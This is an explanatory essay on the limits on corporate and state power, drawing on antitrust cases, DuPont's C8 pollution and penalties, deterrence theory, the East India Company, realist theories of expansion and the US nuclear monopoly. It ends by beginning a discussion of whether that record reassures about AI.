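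The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023, but the case has not yet gone to trial. They object that Amazon can remove a seller's offer from the Buy Box, the part of a product page through which most purchases are made, if the seller charges less on another website. This gives sellers a reason to keep their prices high everywhere, which the FTC says costs American consumers more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says its pricing rules protect customers' trust. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reports that the trial will begin on 29 March 2027, without a jury, though in October the two sides were still arguing over whether it could start then. Knox (2026), in *Amazon’s Monopoly Problem Is Growing*, reports that sellers say Amazon's fees and policies have become worse since the lawsuit began.

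### Powerful but late

One reading of this record is that antitrust keeps firms less powerful than the state. AT&T, then the largest company in the world, gave up most of its assets because it expected to lose in court. Google has to give data to its competitors and let outsiders check its compliance. No firm in these cases had an army or a police force, and none openly refused to obey. The cases may also understate the law's effect, because they leave out the mergers and price-fixing agreements that firms never attempted for fear of a lawsuit.

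The other reading is that antitrust action usually comes after the market has changed. The government sued IBM in 1969 for monopolising the computer industry and dropped the case thirteen years later, when personal computers were already changing the industry. No monopolisation case has broken up a major American company since AT&T, and Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three failed attempts against technology companies in the past two years. Investors do not seem worried. By September 2026, shares in Google's parent company had risen 45 percent since Mehta's decision on remedies, according to ABC News, though enthusiasm about AI probably explains much of the rise.

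The cases support both readings, because they show that the state can overpower a firm but seldom does so quickly. Delay would matter less if new competitors reliably replaced old monopolists. Brinkema and Mehta both treated AI as a possible threat to Google's position, but Google is also a leading AI company. Montoya argues that events since Mehta's decision have strengthened Google's hold on search.

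Even quick antitrust enforcement would not limit a firm that kept growing because it was better than its rivals. Google's lawyers rely on this principle in their appeal, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The government accepts the principle but says that Google's conduct was not competition on the merits. If the appeals court decides that Google won through better search results alone, the Sherman Act will allow it to keep its monopoly, however large it becomes.

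## Does the law restrain a firm that weighs penalties against profits?

A firm that outgrows its rivals must still obey the laws on pollution, fraud and safety. A person may obey them out of conscience, but a firm that cared only about profit would obey them only when breaking them cost more than complying.

### When an offence pays

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as a choice like any other, which needed no special theory of the criminal mind. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, an offence pays if

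gain > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a firm can gain $100 million by ignoring a rule, and regulators have a one-in-three chance of catching and punishing it. A penalty of $200 million is twice the gain, but the firm would expect to pay only $67 million on average, so it would break the rule. Obeying the rule would be more profitable only if the penalty exceeded $300 million.

Delay raises that figure because the firm can invest the money until the penalty comes. At 10 percent a year, $1 grows to about $17.45 in 30 years, so a penalty imposed then would have to exceed $5.2 billion to deter the firm as much as $300 million would today.

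### What DuPont knew about C8

In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026), Shapira and Zingales applied Becker's condition to a real decision by the American chemical company DuPont. From 1951, DuPont made the non-stick coating Teflon with a chemical called PFOA, or C8. Its plant in West Virginia released the chemical into the air, the Ohio River and unmarked landfills. Lawsuits later uncovered thousands of internal documents, which Shapira and Zingales used to reconstruct what the company knew in 1984.

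By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits, and in 1979 the company's laboratory reported that it killed dogs. By then DuPont's scientists also knew that C8 did not break down in the environment and built up in the body. In 1981 the supplier, 3M, warned that the fetuses of exposed rats had eye and nostril defects. DuPont checked the babies of seven women who had worked with C8 while pregnant, and two had eye and nostril defects. The company moved women out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the plant's neighbours. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water near the plant, and tests found C8 in it.

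The heads of DuPont's business units met that May to decide whether to stop using C8, keep using it but burn the waste, or carry on as before. An incinerator would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. The executives understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but $100 million to $200 million a year in profit depended on the chemical. They carried on without the incinerator, and DuPont later more than doubled its production of C8.

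The documents don't show that anyone meant to poison the neighbours. The memo summarising the meeting recorded a consensus that long-term, low-level exposure was not a health hazard, but it left out key findings. An independent panel of scientists later linked C8 to six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

### Why polluting was the profitable choice

Shapira and Zingales converted every cost to its 1984 value. Stopping would have cost DuPont about $1.1 billion in profits, while the incinerator would have cost $18.8 million. A deliberately low estimate put the harm to the health of 70,000 local residents at $369 million, so the incinerator was clearly worth building for society.

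DuPont's shareholders, however, stood to lose only what the company would have to pay. By 2017 it had paid about $1.1 billion in settlements and penalties. Discounted at the 1984 interest rate of 9.8 percent, that was worth about $100 million in 1984. Executives trying to maximize shareholders' money should therefore have built the incinerator only if they thought the chance of having to pay was above 19 percent.

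Shapira and Zingales think the executives would have put the chance lower. Regulators relied largely on companies to report their own dangers. When the US Environmental Protection Agency offered a partial amnesty in 1991, companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. And it took some luck to catch DuPont:

- A farmer whose cattle had died found, through a family connection, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to search their files.
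- West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical checks before they fell ill.
- DuPont's own lawyers had written unguarded emails without realising that the other side could obtain them.
- The residents' lawyers spent settlement money on paying people $400 each to give blood and answer questions, which made a study of about 65,000 people possible.

If each of the four events had a 50 percent chance, the chance of all four happening was about 6 percent. But DuPont's overall chance of getting caught could have been higher, because someone else might have exposed C8 in another way. The calculation also assumes that an incinerator would have saved DuPont the whole $100 million, although the plant had already been polluting for 33 years. If it had saved only half, the executives would have needed to think the chance of paying was above 38 percent for an incinerator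 to make financial sense. Nobody knows what chance they had in mind, or whether they did such a calculation. Shapira and Zingales show that polluting was probably the profitable choice, but not that the executives chose it for that reason.

### The bills since 2017

DuPont moved its Teflon business into a new company, Chemours, in 2015 and spun off its agricultural arm as Corteva in 2019. Ohio alleged that the Chemours spin-off was improper. Chase (2023), in *DuPont and two spin-off firms will pay Ohio $110 million*, reports that the three companies agreed in 2021 to share up to $4 billion in costs from the family of chemicals known as PFAS.

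The table lists the main payments and their 1984 values at the same 9.8 percent rate. It treats each settlement as if the companies had paid it all at once.

| Year | Who or what the money was for | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Local drinking water, a health study and medical checks | $457 million | $64 million |
| 2005 | Federal case over withheld information | $16.5 million | $2 million |
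| 2017 | About 3,500 personal injury claims | $670 million | $31 million |
| 2023 | Public water systems across the US | $1.185 billion | $31 million |
| 2023 | Ohio | $110 million | $3 million |
| 2026 | New Jersey | $2 billion | $39 million |
| 2026 | North Carolina | $590 million | $12 million |
| 2026 | Federal settlement with Chemours | $450 million | $9 million |
| | **Total** | **$5.5 billion** | **$191 million** |

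These sums make the law look stricter than it was, because much of the money concerns other plants, other chemicals or firefighting foam, and the largest settlements are paid over many years. The New Jersey payments are spread over 25 years, according to Water Online's *Federal Court Approves Historic PFAS Settlements Valued At Approximately $2.5 Billion* (2026), and DuPont (2025) put their present value, excluding the cleanup work, at about $500 million. DuPont (2026) put the present value of the North Carolina payments at $355 million. However, the table omits nearly $1.2 billion that Chemours has spent under a 2019 order to stop discharges from its North Carolina plant, according to the North Carolina Department of Environmental Quality's *Attorney General Jackson, DEQ Secretary Wilson announce nearly $600M deal with DuPont/Chemours* (2026).

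Counting everything in the table, the incinerator was worth building if the chance of paying was above about 10 percent, instead of 19. More than $4 billion in extra settlements therefore only halved the threshold. Shapira and Zingales calculate that if DuPont had paid the original penalties ten years sooner, it would have fallen further, to 7.4 percent.

The companies may have to pay more, because their settlement with the water systems left out personal injury claims, according to ASDWA's *Dupont, Chemours, and Corteva Agree to Pay Nearly $1.2 Billion* (2023). Earlier penalties also did not end the violations at the West Virginia plant, according to the government's allegations. The Justice Department's *Chemours Agrees to $450M Landmark Settlement Agreement for Releases of PFAS* alleges that Chemours broke its discharge permits there and at two other plants, and that violations continued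 for more than a decade. Only $22.5 million of the $450 million is a penalty, and the rest pays for pollution controls and clean water.

### How often do firms get caught?

DuPont is a single case, which Shapira and Zingales chose because a rich and respected company seemed unlikely to behave this way. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, provides a broader estimate for fraud, finding that only about a third comes to light. The estimate is based on the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, in 2002. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors and attracted much closer scrutiny than other companies. Suppose ordinary scrutiny exposes fraud at 3 companies in 100 and close scrutiny at 9 in 100. If fraud is equally common in both groups, ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third of it, and less if close scrutiny also misses some. The method would exaggerate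 hidden fraud if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies.

Dyck and colleagues estimate that about 10 percent of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in any year. Much of this fraud is an agency problem in which managers harm their own firm's shareholders, so it is poor evidence of how firms weigh penalties against profits.

Many large companies break the law repeatedly. In *White Collar Crime* (1949), the criminologist Edwin Sutherland counted 980 legal decisions, most of them civil or administrative, against 70 of the largest US corporations. All but two of the corporations had at least two decisions against them. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, said that 10 to 20 percent of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had already made one with the Justice Department. These numbers show that a first penalty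 often fails to prevent a second offence. They do not show that large companies are less honest than small ones, because a company with 200,000 staff has more chances to offend than one with 200.

Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction. The company and three executives agreed to pay more than $600 million. In 2020 it pleaded guilty again, partly to deceiving the government about its efforts to prevent misuse of its drugs, a deception that began in the same month as the first plea.

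Fines seem to work much better when regulators can easily see the offence and act quickly. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills, which had to measure and report their own discharges every month. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), they found that one additional fine cut violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the reduction came from mills other than the one fined, which had apparently learnt that the regulator was serious. Regulators had no comparable reports on C8, because the law presumed that chemicals already in use in 1976 were safe. DuPont had helped to shape that law, an example of the regulatory capture that Stigler described.

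### Fines that no firm can pay

If catching offenders is difficult, the government can try to meet Becker's condition by raising the penalty instead, which costs it very little. But a firm cannot pay more than it has. Suppose the firm in the first example is worth $150 million, including the $100 million it gained by breaking the rule. A one-in-three chance of losing everything costs it $50 million on average, so the offence is still profitable, however large the fine. Limited liability usually prevents the court from making shareholders pay the rest of the fine.

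Owners can also take their money out before the firm has to pay a penalty. Members of the Sackler family, who owned Purdue, withdrew about $11 billion in the years before it went bankrupt in 2019. In 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected a bankruptcy plan that would have protected them from further lawsuits in return for a contribution, and they later agreed to pay up to $7 billion over 15 years. To guard against a similar problem, New Jersey made DuPont and its successors set up a $475 million reserve in case one of them fails to meet its obligations. The study of parent companies and their subsidiaries' pollution also suggests that firms respond to limits on what they can lose.

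Prosecutors may hesitate to ruin a large firm even when they could. Andersen had about 85,000 staff worldwide when a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002. The conviction destroyed the firm, and little of it was left when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later.

Larger penalties also give firms more reason to hide what they know. A DuPont lawyer ran workshops on what employees should avoid writing down about the chemical C8. Shapira and Zingales recount that when company scientists asked in 1991 for money to study its effects, executives refused and decided to "do the study after we are sued".

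### Is a fine just a price?

In *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers* (1982), the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued that managers have no ethical duty to obey economic regulations just because they exist. They held that the size of a penalty reflects how much the legislature wants firms to give up in order to comply, so managers should break a rule when doing so earns more than the penalty. Their argument excluded violence and other acts that people consider wrong in themselves.

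Weighing penalties against profits can be reasonable for some rules. A delivery company that double-parks and pays the ticket may save its customers more time than other drivers lose. If the expected penalty equals the harm, the company will break the rule only when the benefit exceeds the harm, so society gains.

The argument fails when expected penalties are lower than the harm. DuPont's penalties up to 2017 were worth only about a quarter of the $369 million in harm that Shapira and Zingales estimated, even before allowing for the chance that DuPont would never pay. Counting every payment in the table raises the share to about half. A firm can also help keep the penalty low by lobbying for weak rules or hiding evidence, so the "price" does not reliably show what the public would accept.

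Other critics reject the comparison with prices. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter defined a price as payment for doing something permitted and a sanction as punishment for doing something forbidden. Serving a prison sentence for fraud does not buy the right to commit it in the way that a parking fee buys the use of a space. In *Corporate Compliance with the Law in the Era of Efficiency* (1998), Cynthia Williams argued that treating law as a list of prices undermines the voluntary obedience on which most law depends. Police and inspectors could not cope if everyone weighed the chance of being caught before obeying each rule.

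Treating a penalty as a price may also change how people behave. In Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's study *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), some Israeli day-care centres began fining parents for collecting children late. Late pickups roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently begun to see lateness as a service they could buy. The fine was very small, however, and a large one might have deterred them.

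Delaware's courts side with the critics. The business judgment rule, which protects directors who make generous or foolish decisions, does not protect those who knowingly break the law for profit. In 2011 the Delaware judge Leo Strine considered a lawsuit against the directors of Massey Energy, a coal company with a long record of safety violations, after an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers", Strine wrote. But the duty not to knowingly break the law is hard to enforce if directors never learn what their staff are doing. Since 2019 Delaware's courts have become more willing to hear claims that directors failed to watch for serious risks, although a 2025 law made it harder for shareholders to get the internal documents they need to support such claims.

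### Punishing managers

A threat to a manager can deter an offence when a threat to the firm does not, because the manager receives only a small share of the gain. Suppose a manager owns 1 percent of the firm in the first example. The offence brings the firm $100 million but the manager only $1 million. With the same one-in-three chance of detection, a personal penalty must be equivalent to losing just over $3 million to deter the manager, compared with $300 million for the firm. Many people would give up far more than $3 million to avoid several years in prison. A company can pay a manager's legal bills, and its insurance may cover a civil settlement, but it cannot serve the manager's prison sentence. Prison deters people because they fear it and because their lives are short. Neither restraint applies to the firm itself, so the threat works only if a human makes the decisions.

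Managers face a real threat of personal punishment for some offences. In *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin examined what happened to people whom US regulators held responsible for false company accounts. By the end of the enforcement period, 93 percent had lost their jobs. Criminal charges were filed against 28 percent, and prison sentences averaged 4.3 years.

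It is often weak for other offences. Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, received a year in prison and a $250,000 fine in 2016 for conspiring to violate mine safety standards, after a jury acquitted him of more serious charges. The three Purdue executives who pleaded guilty in 2007 avoided prison. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett found in *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015) that prosecutors had charged individuals in only about a third of the cases in which companies settled criminal matters without a conviction.

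Prosecutors usually have to prove what a particular person knew, and in a large company different people know different parts of what happened. Delay makes this harder, and protects managers even more than it protects the firm. When national newspapers began covering C8 in 2003, 19 of the 29 people who had been DuPont directors in 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no press coverage blaming the executives who had decided to keep using C8. Chad Holliday, who ran DuPont for most of the 2000s, wrote a book on sustainable business and later chaired Bank of America.

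The evidence that punishing individuals deters corporate crime is weaker than the argument for it. Scott Hammond, a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, reported that some international cartels had fixed prices around the world but avoided the United States because their members feared prison there. The theory predicts this, but the report comes from a prosecutor and covers only cases that prosecutors found. *What Works?* (2016), a review of research on corporate crime by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, found that punishment alone had no consistent effect, and that combining it with measures such as inspections worked better. Few of the studies could isolate the effect of the threat of prison.

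A better test comes from nineteenth-century New England, where bank managers could lose their own property if their bank failed. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only if the couple married after the law changed. A banker who had married just before the change therefore had more to lose than one who had married just after. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran compared the two groups between 1867 and 1880 in *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021). Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more money in the depression of the 1870s. The difference was greatest among bankers with rich wives.

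## What has stopped states, and a company with an army, from expanding without limit?

American courts could make DuPont pay because its plants, money and managers were within their reach. The English East India Company did most of its business in places months by sea from the nearest English judge. It had a legal monopoly that kept out English competitors, and its army eventually grew larger than Britain's. Powerful states have even more freedom, because no court can reliably enforce a ruling against them.

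### From warehouses to taxes

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it the sole right to English trade with Asia. Its ships took months to arrive, so it kept agents in India to buy cloth and spices in advance, and warehouses to store the goods. It then built walls and hired guards to protect the warehouses. By 1700 it had fortified settlements at Madras, Bombay and Calcutta, and its charter let it make war on non-Christian rulers.

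At first the Company could not win such wars. In 1686 it attacked the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India, and lost. It had to pay a fine and ask for the emperor's pardon. But the empire began to break up after 1707, and in the 1740s the Company started hiring many more Indian soldiers to fight its French rival. At Plassey in 1757, about 3,000 of its troops under Robert Clive defeated the far larger army of the nawab (ruler) of Bengal. Clive had secretly promised the throne to one of the nawab's generals, who held his men back. The Company won again at Buxar in 1764, and a year later the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces.

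Clive expected the Company to make a net gain of £1.65 million a year. It could now buy Indian goods with Indian taxes instead of shipping silver from London. It raised its dividend from 6 percent in 1766 to 12.5 percent in 1771.

Famine struck Bengal in 1770 after the rains failed. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, estimated that it had killed a third of the population, or about 10 million people, though some modern historians think the number was much lower. The East India Company provided little relief. Hastings reported that it collected more tax in 1771 than it had in 1768, before the famine.

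### What the employees took

Despite these taxes, the Company ran out of money in 1772, partly because of its own staff. A junior clerk might earn only £5 a year but could trade within Asia on his own account. The Company's goods travelled through Bengal free of customs duties, and employees used its passes for their private goods too. In 1763 the nawab Mir Qasim abolished the duties for everyone, which ended the employees' advantage over Indian merchants. The Company's officials in Calcutta used the shareholders' army to go to war with him, partly to protect their own private trade, and that war led to Buxar.

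Employees also received presents from Indian rulers who wanted their support. A parliamentary committee later counted more than £2 million in such presents given between Plassey and 1765. This is an extreme agency problem. If a war costs a company £1 million and brings in £600,000, its shareholders lose £400,000, but the dozen officials who chose it may still go home rich.

Sending these fortunes home further damaged the Company. Employees paid cash into its treasury in Bengal and received bills that its London office had to honour. More than £1 million of these bills came due just as a banking crisis made it hard to borrow and the Company had warehouses full of unsold tea. The government rescued it with a £1.4 million loan. According to the thesis *Trade and Finance in the Bengal Presidency 1793-1833*, financial trouble returned between 1785 and 1793 and forced the Company to set aside space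 on its ships for sending private fortunes home.

### Parliament takes over

The rescue gave Parliament an opportunity to impose conditions, and it gradually took control over the next 85 years.

| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1773 | Limited dividends until the Company repaid the loan, named a governor-general and council, and provided for a royal court in Calcutta |
| 1784 | Created a government board to direct the Company's political and military decisions |
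| 1813 | Ended its monopoly of trade with India, except in tea |
| 1833 | Ended its remaining trade, so that it only governed |
| 1858 | Transferred its territory and army to the Crown after a rebellion that began among its Indian soldiers |

The East India Company resisted by lobbying. In 1783 a bill to replace its directors passed the House of Commons, but the Company and King George III persuaded the House of Lords to reject it. The Company never turned its army against Parliament. Its directors and shareholders lived in Britain, and without a charter it had no legal right to trade.

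However, Parliament's control did not stop the conquests. The 1784 act declared schemes of conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation", but by 1849 the Company had taken Mysore, the Maratha lands, Sind and the Punjab. According to Wikipedia's *East India Company*, the Company's army had grown to about 260,000 men by 1803, roughly twice the size of the British army before its expansion to fight Napoleon.

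Many of these wars did not serve the shareholders either. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, conquered so much territory that the Company's debts nearly doubled. The directors objected, but letters took about six months each way, and ministers in London often sympathised with him because they feared French influence in India. Officers also had a financial reason to fight. After capturing Mysore's capital in 1799, the army shared out more than £1 million of the ruler's treasure.

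The Company therefore shows what an organisation can do when nobody nearby can stop it. But much of its expansion did not come from the steady pursuit of profit, and a better-run company might have conquered less of India and paid higher dividends.

### How much power is enough?

Political scientists disagree about whether a state ever has enough power. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer argued that great powers want more until they dominate their region, a view known as offensive realism. It rests on five premises: no authority stands above states to protect them; great powers have some ability to attack each other; no state can be certain what others intend, now or in the future; states want above all to survive; and they think fairly rationally about how to do it.

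A state that cannot call the police or trust its neighbours is safest if it is much stronger than they are, so these premises give it a reason to seek power even if it does not enjoy having it. It cannot work out how large an advantage will keep it safe for decades, so it takes more whenever the likely gain outweighs the risk. Oceans make conquering the whole world almost impossible, so a great power aims to dominate its own region and to stop any other state from dominating another. Mearsheimer thinks that in modern times only the United States has achieved this.

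In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz had earlier drawn a more cautious conclusion from similar premises. On this view, which became known as defensive realism, states mainly want to keep their position. A state that grows too strong frightens the others, which arm themselves and form alliances against it, a response Waltz called balancing. If balancing works, extra power eventually makes a state less safe, so a state that seeks only security has a satiation point.

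Both sides can cite Germany's history. Prussia fought three wars between 1864 and 1871 and united Germany under its rule without provoking a coalition, as Mearsheimer's theory would allow. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck then called Germany a satiated power and spent much of the next two decades reassuring its neighbours. Later German leaders built a large navy and demanded more influence abroad, and by 1907 Britain, France and Russia had settled their quarrels with one another and drawn together against Germany.

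Mearsheimer also cites a count of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980 in which the side that started the war won 39 times, or about 60 percent. So aggression often succeeds on the battlefield, but a state can win a war and still be less secure afterwards.

### How often balancing fails

Suppose four states have 40, 25, 20 and 15 units of military strength. The three weaker states have 60 between them and can stop the strongest if they act together. But if the strongest first conquers the weakest and gains its strength, it has 55 against 45, and the other two can no longer stop it even together.

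Each of the three has reasons to wait. Fighting is expensive, and each would rather let the other two do it. The weakest might even join the strongest in return for a share of the conquests. It also isn't always clear in advance which state will become the danger.

Waltz thought that balancing usually overcame these problems. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) tested this against eight studies of international systems outside modern Europe, including the ancient Middle East, Greece, India and China. In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) report from the same research that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". By hegemony they mean one state's effective control over the foreign policy of others.

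In China, the state of Qin conquered its last six major rivals between 230 and 221 BCE, after generations of breaking up their alliances and bribing their ministers. The East India Company also benefited from divisions among its rivals. The Marathas and Hyderabad helped it defeat Mysore in 1792, and the Company defeated the Marathas a decade later.

Several systems in the eight studies are famous because an empire took them over, so the studies may overstate how often balancing fails. They still refute the claim that it works everywhere. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), which summarises a review of four books on the subject, concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory.

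Modern Europe avoided a lasting hegemony, but with outside help. Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio's observation that new powers from the edges, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly joined the opposition to the strongest state at the centre. A state that threatened to dominate the whole world would face no such newcomers.

Waltz's balancing theory also fits poorly with its most recent test case, the period after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The United States then had no equal, and the theory predicted that other major states would unite against it. They did not, which ACOUP's *The Status Quo Coalition* (2023), an essay on a history blog, treats as a striking exception to the usual pattern. The explanation may be that many of them felt safer under American protection than without it.

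Even successful empires stopped expanding. Rome dominated the Mediterranean for centuries but still had Parthia to its east and German tribes to its north. One reason is that rulers found distant provinces harder to control, much as head offices lose control as firms add layers of managers. Kaufman and colleagues therefore count better administration among the things that let empires grow.

### States that disappear and borders that move

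If balancing often fails, many states should have disappeared, and nearly half of those on the map in 1816 no longer exist, according to E-International Relations' *Interview* with the political scientist Tanisha Fazal. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to disappear. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer first. Poland, which lay between Russia, Prussia and Austria, disappeared this way in 1795. Fazal also found that a state's own power had little to do with whether it survived.

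Violent state deaths almost stopped after 1945. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition restored its independence within seven months. Fazal attributes the decline largely to a norm against conquest that the United States supported. Her later essay *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths too, but notes that the United States wanted to replace their governments, not take their land.

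Smaller conquests continued. The political scientist Dan Altman has catalogued 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024 (Dickey Center, *Dan Altman*, 2026). Before 1945, a state often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Altman found that states now more often seize a small area quickly and hope that its owner will not fight to get it back. They increasingly choose places with few people and no garrison. In 1999, for example, Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain posts near Kargil that Indian troops had left for the winter, but India fought to recover them.

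In Altman's data, large conquests have declined but seizures of small, undefended places have not. If states had come to regard taking land as wrong, both should have declined, so states seem to be avoiding war more than conquest.

Such seizures often bring the state little of value. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) argue that many of them begin with officers who want to advance their careers, and that the value of the land or the ethnicity of its people rarely explains them. If so, some national armies today have an agency problem like the East India Company's.

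Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 looked more like past conquests. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls it an outlier because Russia tried to capture an entire country. Ukrainian forces drove the Russians back from the capital within weeks, and other countries supplied weapons and money. Russia claimed to annex four regions that it only partly controlled, and 143 countries condemned this at the United Nations. By late 2025 it held about a fifth of Ukraine, and the British government estimated that more than a million Russian soldiers had been killed or wounded. Ukrainian resistance and foreign weapons did much more to limit Russia's gains than the condemnation, which did not make Russia leave.

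Other conflicts of the decade fit Altman's pattern better. When the Syrian government fell in December 2024, Israel moved troops into a thinly populated buffer zone across the border, and Syria did not fight back. Azerbaijan retook Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023 in about a day, but most states already recognised the region as Azerbaijani.

In *Holding the World Together?*, Schultz (2025) estimates that 80 percent of neighbouring pairs of states have either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago. Only 24 pairs, about 7 percent, have a current dispute in which either side has threatened or used force in the past twenty years.

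### When only one state had the bomb

From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It never used this monopoly to try to conquer the Soviet Union or forcibly stop it from building a bomb. That looks like strong evidence against Mearsheimer, though some Americans did propose using force. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

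The American government instead proposed international control without a threat. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have run or supervised all dangerous nuclear work, including uranium mining, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. American leaders had offered to end their monopoly, but their terms would have let them keep it in the meantime and left their scientists with knowledge that nobody else had.

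Moral restraint probably mattered. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that there be no more atomic attacks without his permission and told his cabinet that killing another 100,000 people was too horrible to contemplate. In 1948, when the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin, he supplied the city by air instead of forcing a way through.

But an attack might not have worked. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later. In May 1949 the military's Harmon committee considered a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. Conquest would also have required an enormous invasion.

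American leaders also didn't know how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by the middle of 1953. The first Soviet test came less than two months after that estimate. Leaders who expected several more years had less reason to act at once. They also didn't know where all the Soviet nuclear sites were.

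The prospect of heavy losses and an uncertain result does not fully explain why the United States never attacked the Soviet Union, because its shortage of bombs and troops was partly a choice. A government set on domination would have kept its army and built bombs as fast as possible. The United States instead cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to 1.6 million in two years, under pressure from families, Congress and soldiers who protested to be sent home. By 1953 it had more than a thousand nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had about a tenth as many. President Eisenhower's government considered preventive war and formally rejected it in 1954, though by then the Soviet Union could have retaliated against Europe with nuclear weapons.

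The episode is therefore evidence against the idea that a state will always take the greatest advantage it can get. It gives much less evidence about what a state would do if domination were easy and sure to succeed, because the United States never had that option.

### Rivals, costs, voters and norms

Rivals have stopped some of the most dangerous conquerors, including Napoleon and Hitler, but they often act late or help the wrong side. The cost of ruling more territory is a more dependable limit, because it rises even when no coalition forms. Suppose every province an empire adds pays £10 million a year in taxes. The first costs £4 million a year to hold, and each later one costs £2 million more than the one before because it is farther away. The empire gains from the first three provinces, breaks even on the fourth and loses money on the fifth. Coase explained the limits of firms in much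 the same way.

Resistance from an empire's subjects raises these costs further. The United States overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq within weeks, then spent years and enormous sums fighting insurgents. The gains from conquest have also fallen in many places. A state can now buy oil or sell software abroad without governing anyone there, as Schultz notes, although this would change if countries stopped trading freely.

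Domestic politics has both restrained and aided expansion. American voters wanted their soldiers home in 1945, and rulers everywhere need people who will fight and pay taxes. But ambitious officers have started conflicts that their governments did not need, and British politicians who objected to conquest in 1784 kept most of what the Company conquered.

Norms are the hardest of the four to measure. Hathaway and Patrick (2025) point out in *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?* that for hundreds of years states could lawfully go to war to settle their disputes. The United Nations Charter banned this in 1945, just as nuclear weapons were making war more dangerous and the United States was becoming the strongest power. All three changes could explain why fewer states died afterwards. The contrast with earlier centuries is also less sharp than it seems. Goettlich (2025) finds in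 *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* that nineteenth-century European law already placed real limits on conquest.

Altman's evidence suggests that the norm does little to protect an empty island or an unguarded ridge. It may do more for a whole country, because a rule that everyone recognises makes it easier to assemble a coalition, as in Kuwait. But the coalition still needs a member with enough soldiers and weapons. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Monica Hakimi on Territorial Conflict and International Law*, Hakimi warns that growing doubt about whether the United States would defend existing borders puts the ban on annexation at risk. If the United States does stop defending them, what happens to small states with stronger neighbours will show how much the norm can do without American support.

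## Is the record of firms and states a reason to worry less about AI?

Firms and states have done enormous harm, but none has conquered the world or wiped out humanity. Some writers cite them as a warning about AI, because they think people have already lost some control to corporations. Others find the comparison reassuring, since people have lived with powerful organisations for centuries and mostly kept them in check.

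### Corporations as the first artificial agents

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2012) used a standard textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Corporations, governments, churches and unions all fit this definition. Kuipers argued that a large corporation is a separate agent from even its most powerful member, since Apple pushed out its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985.

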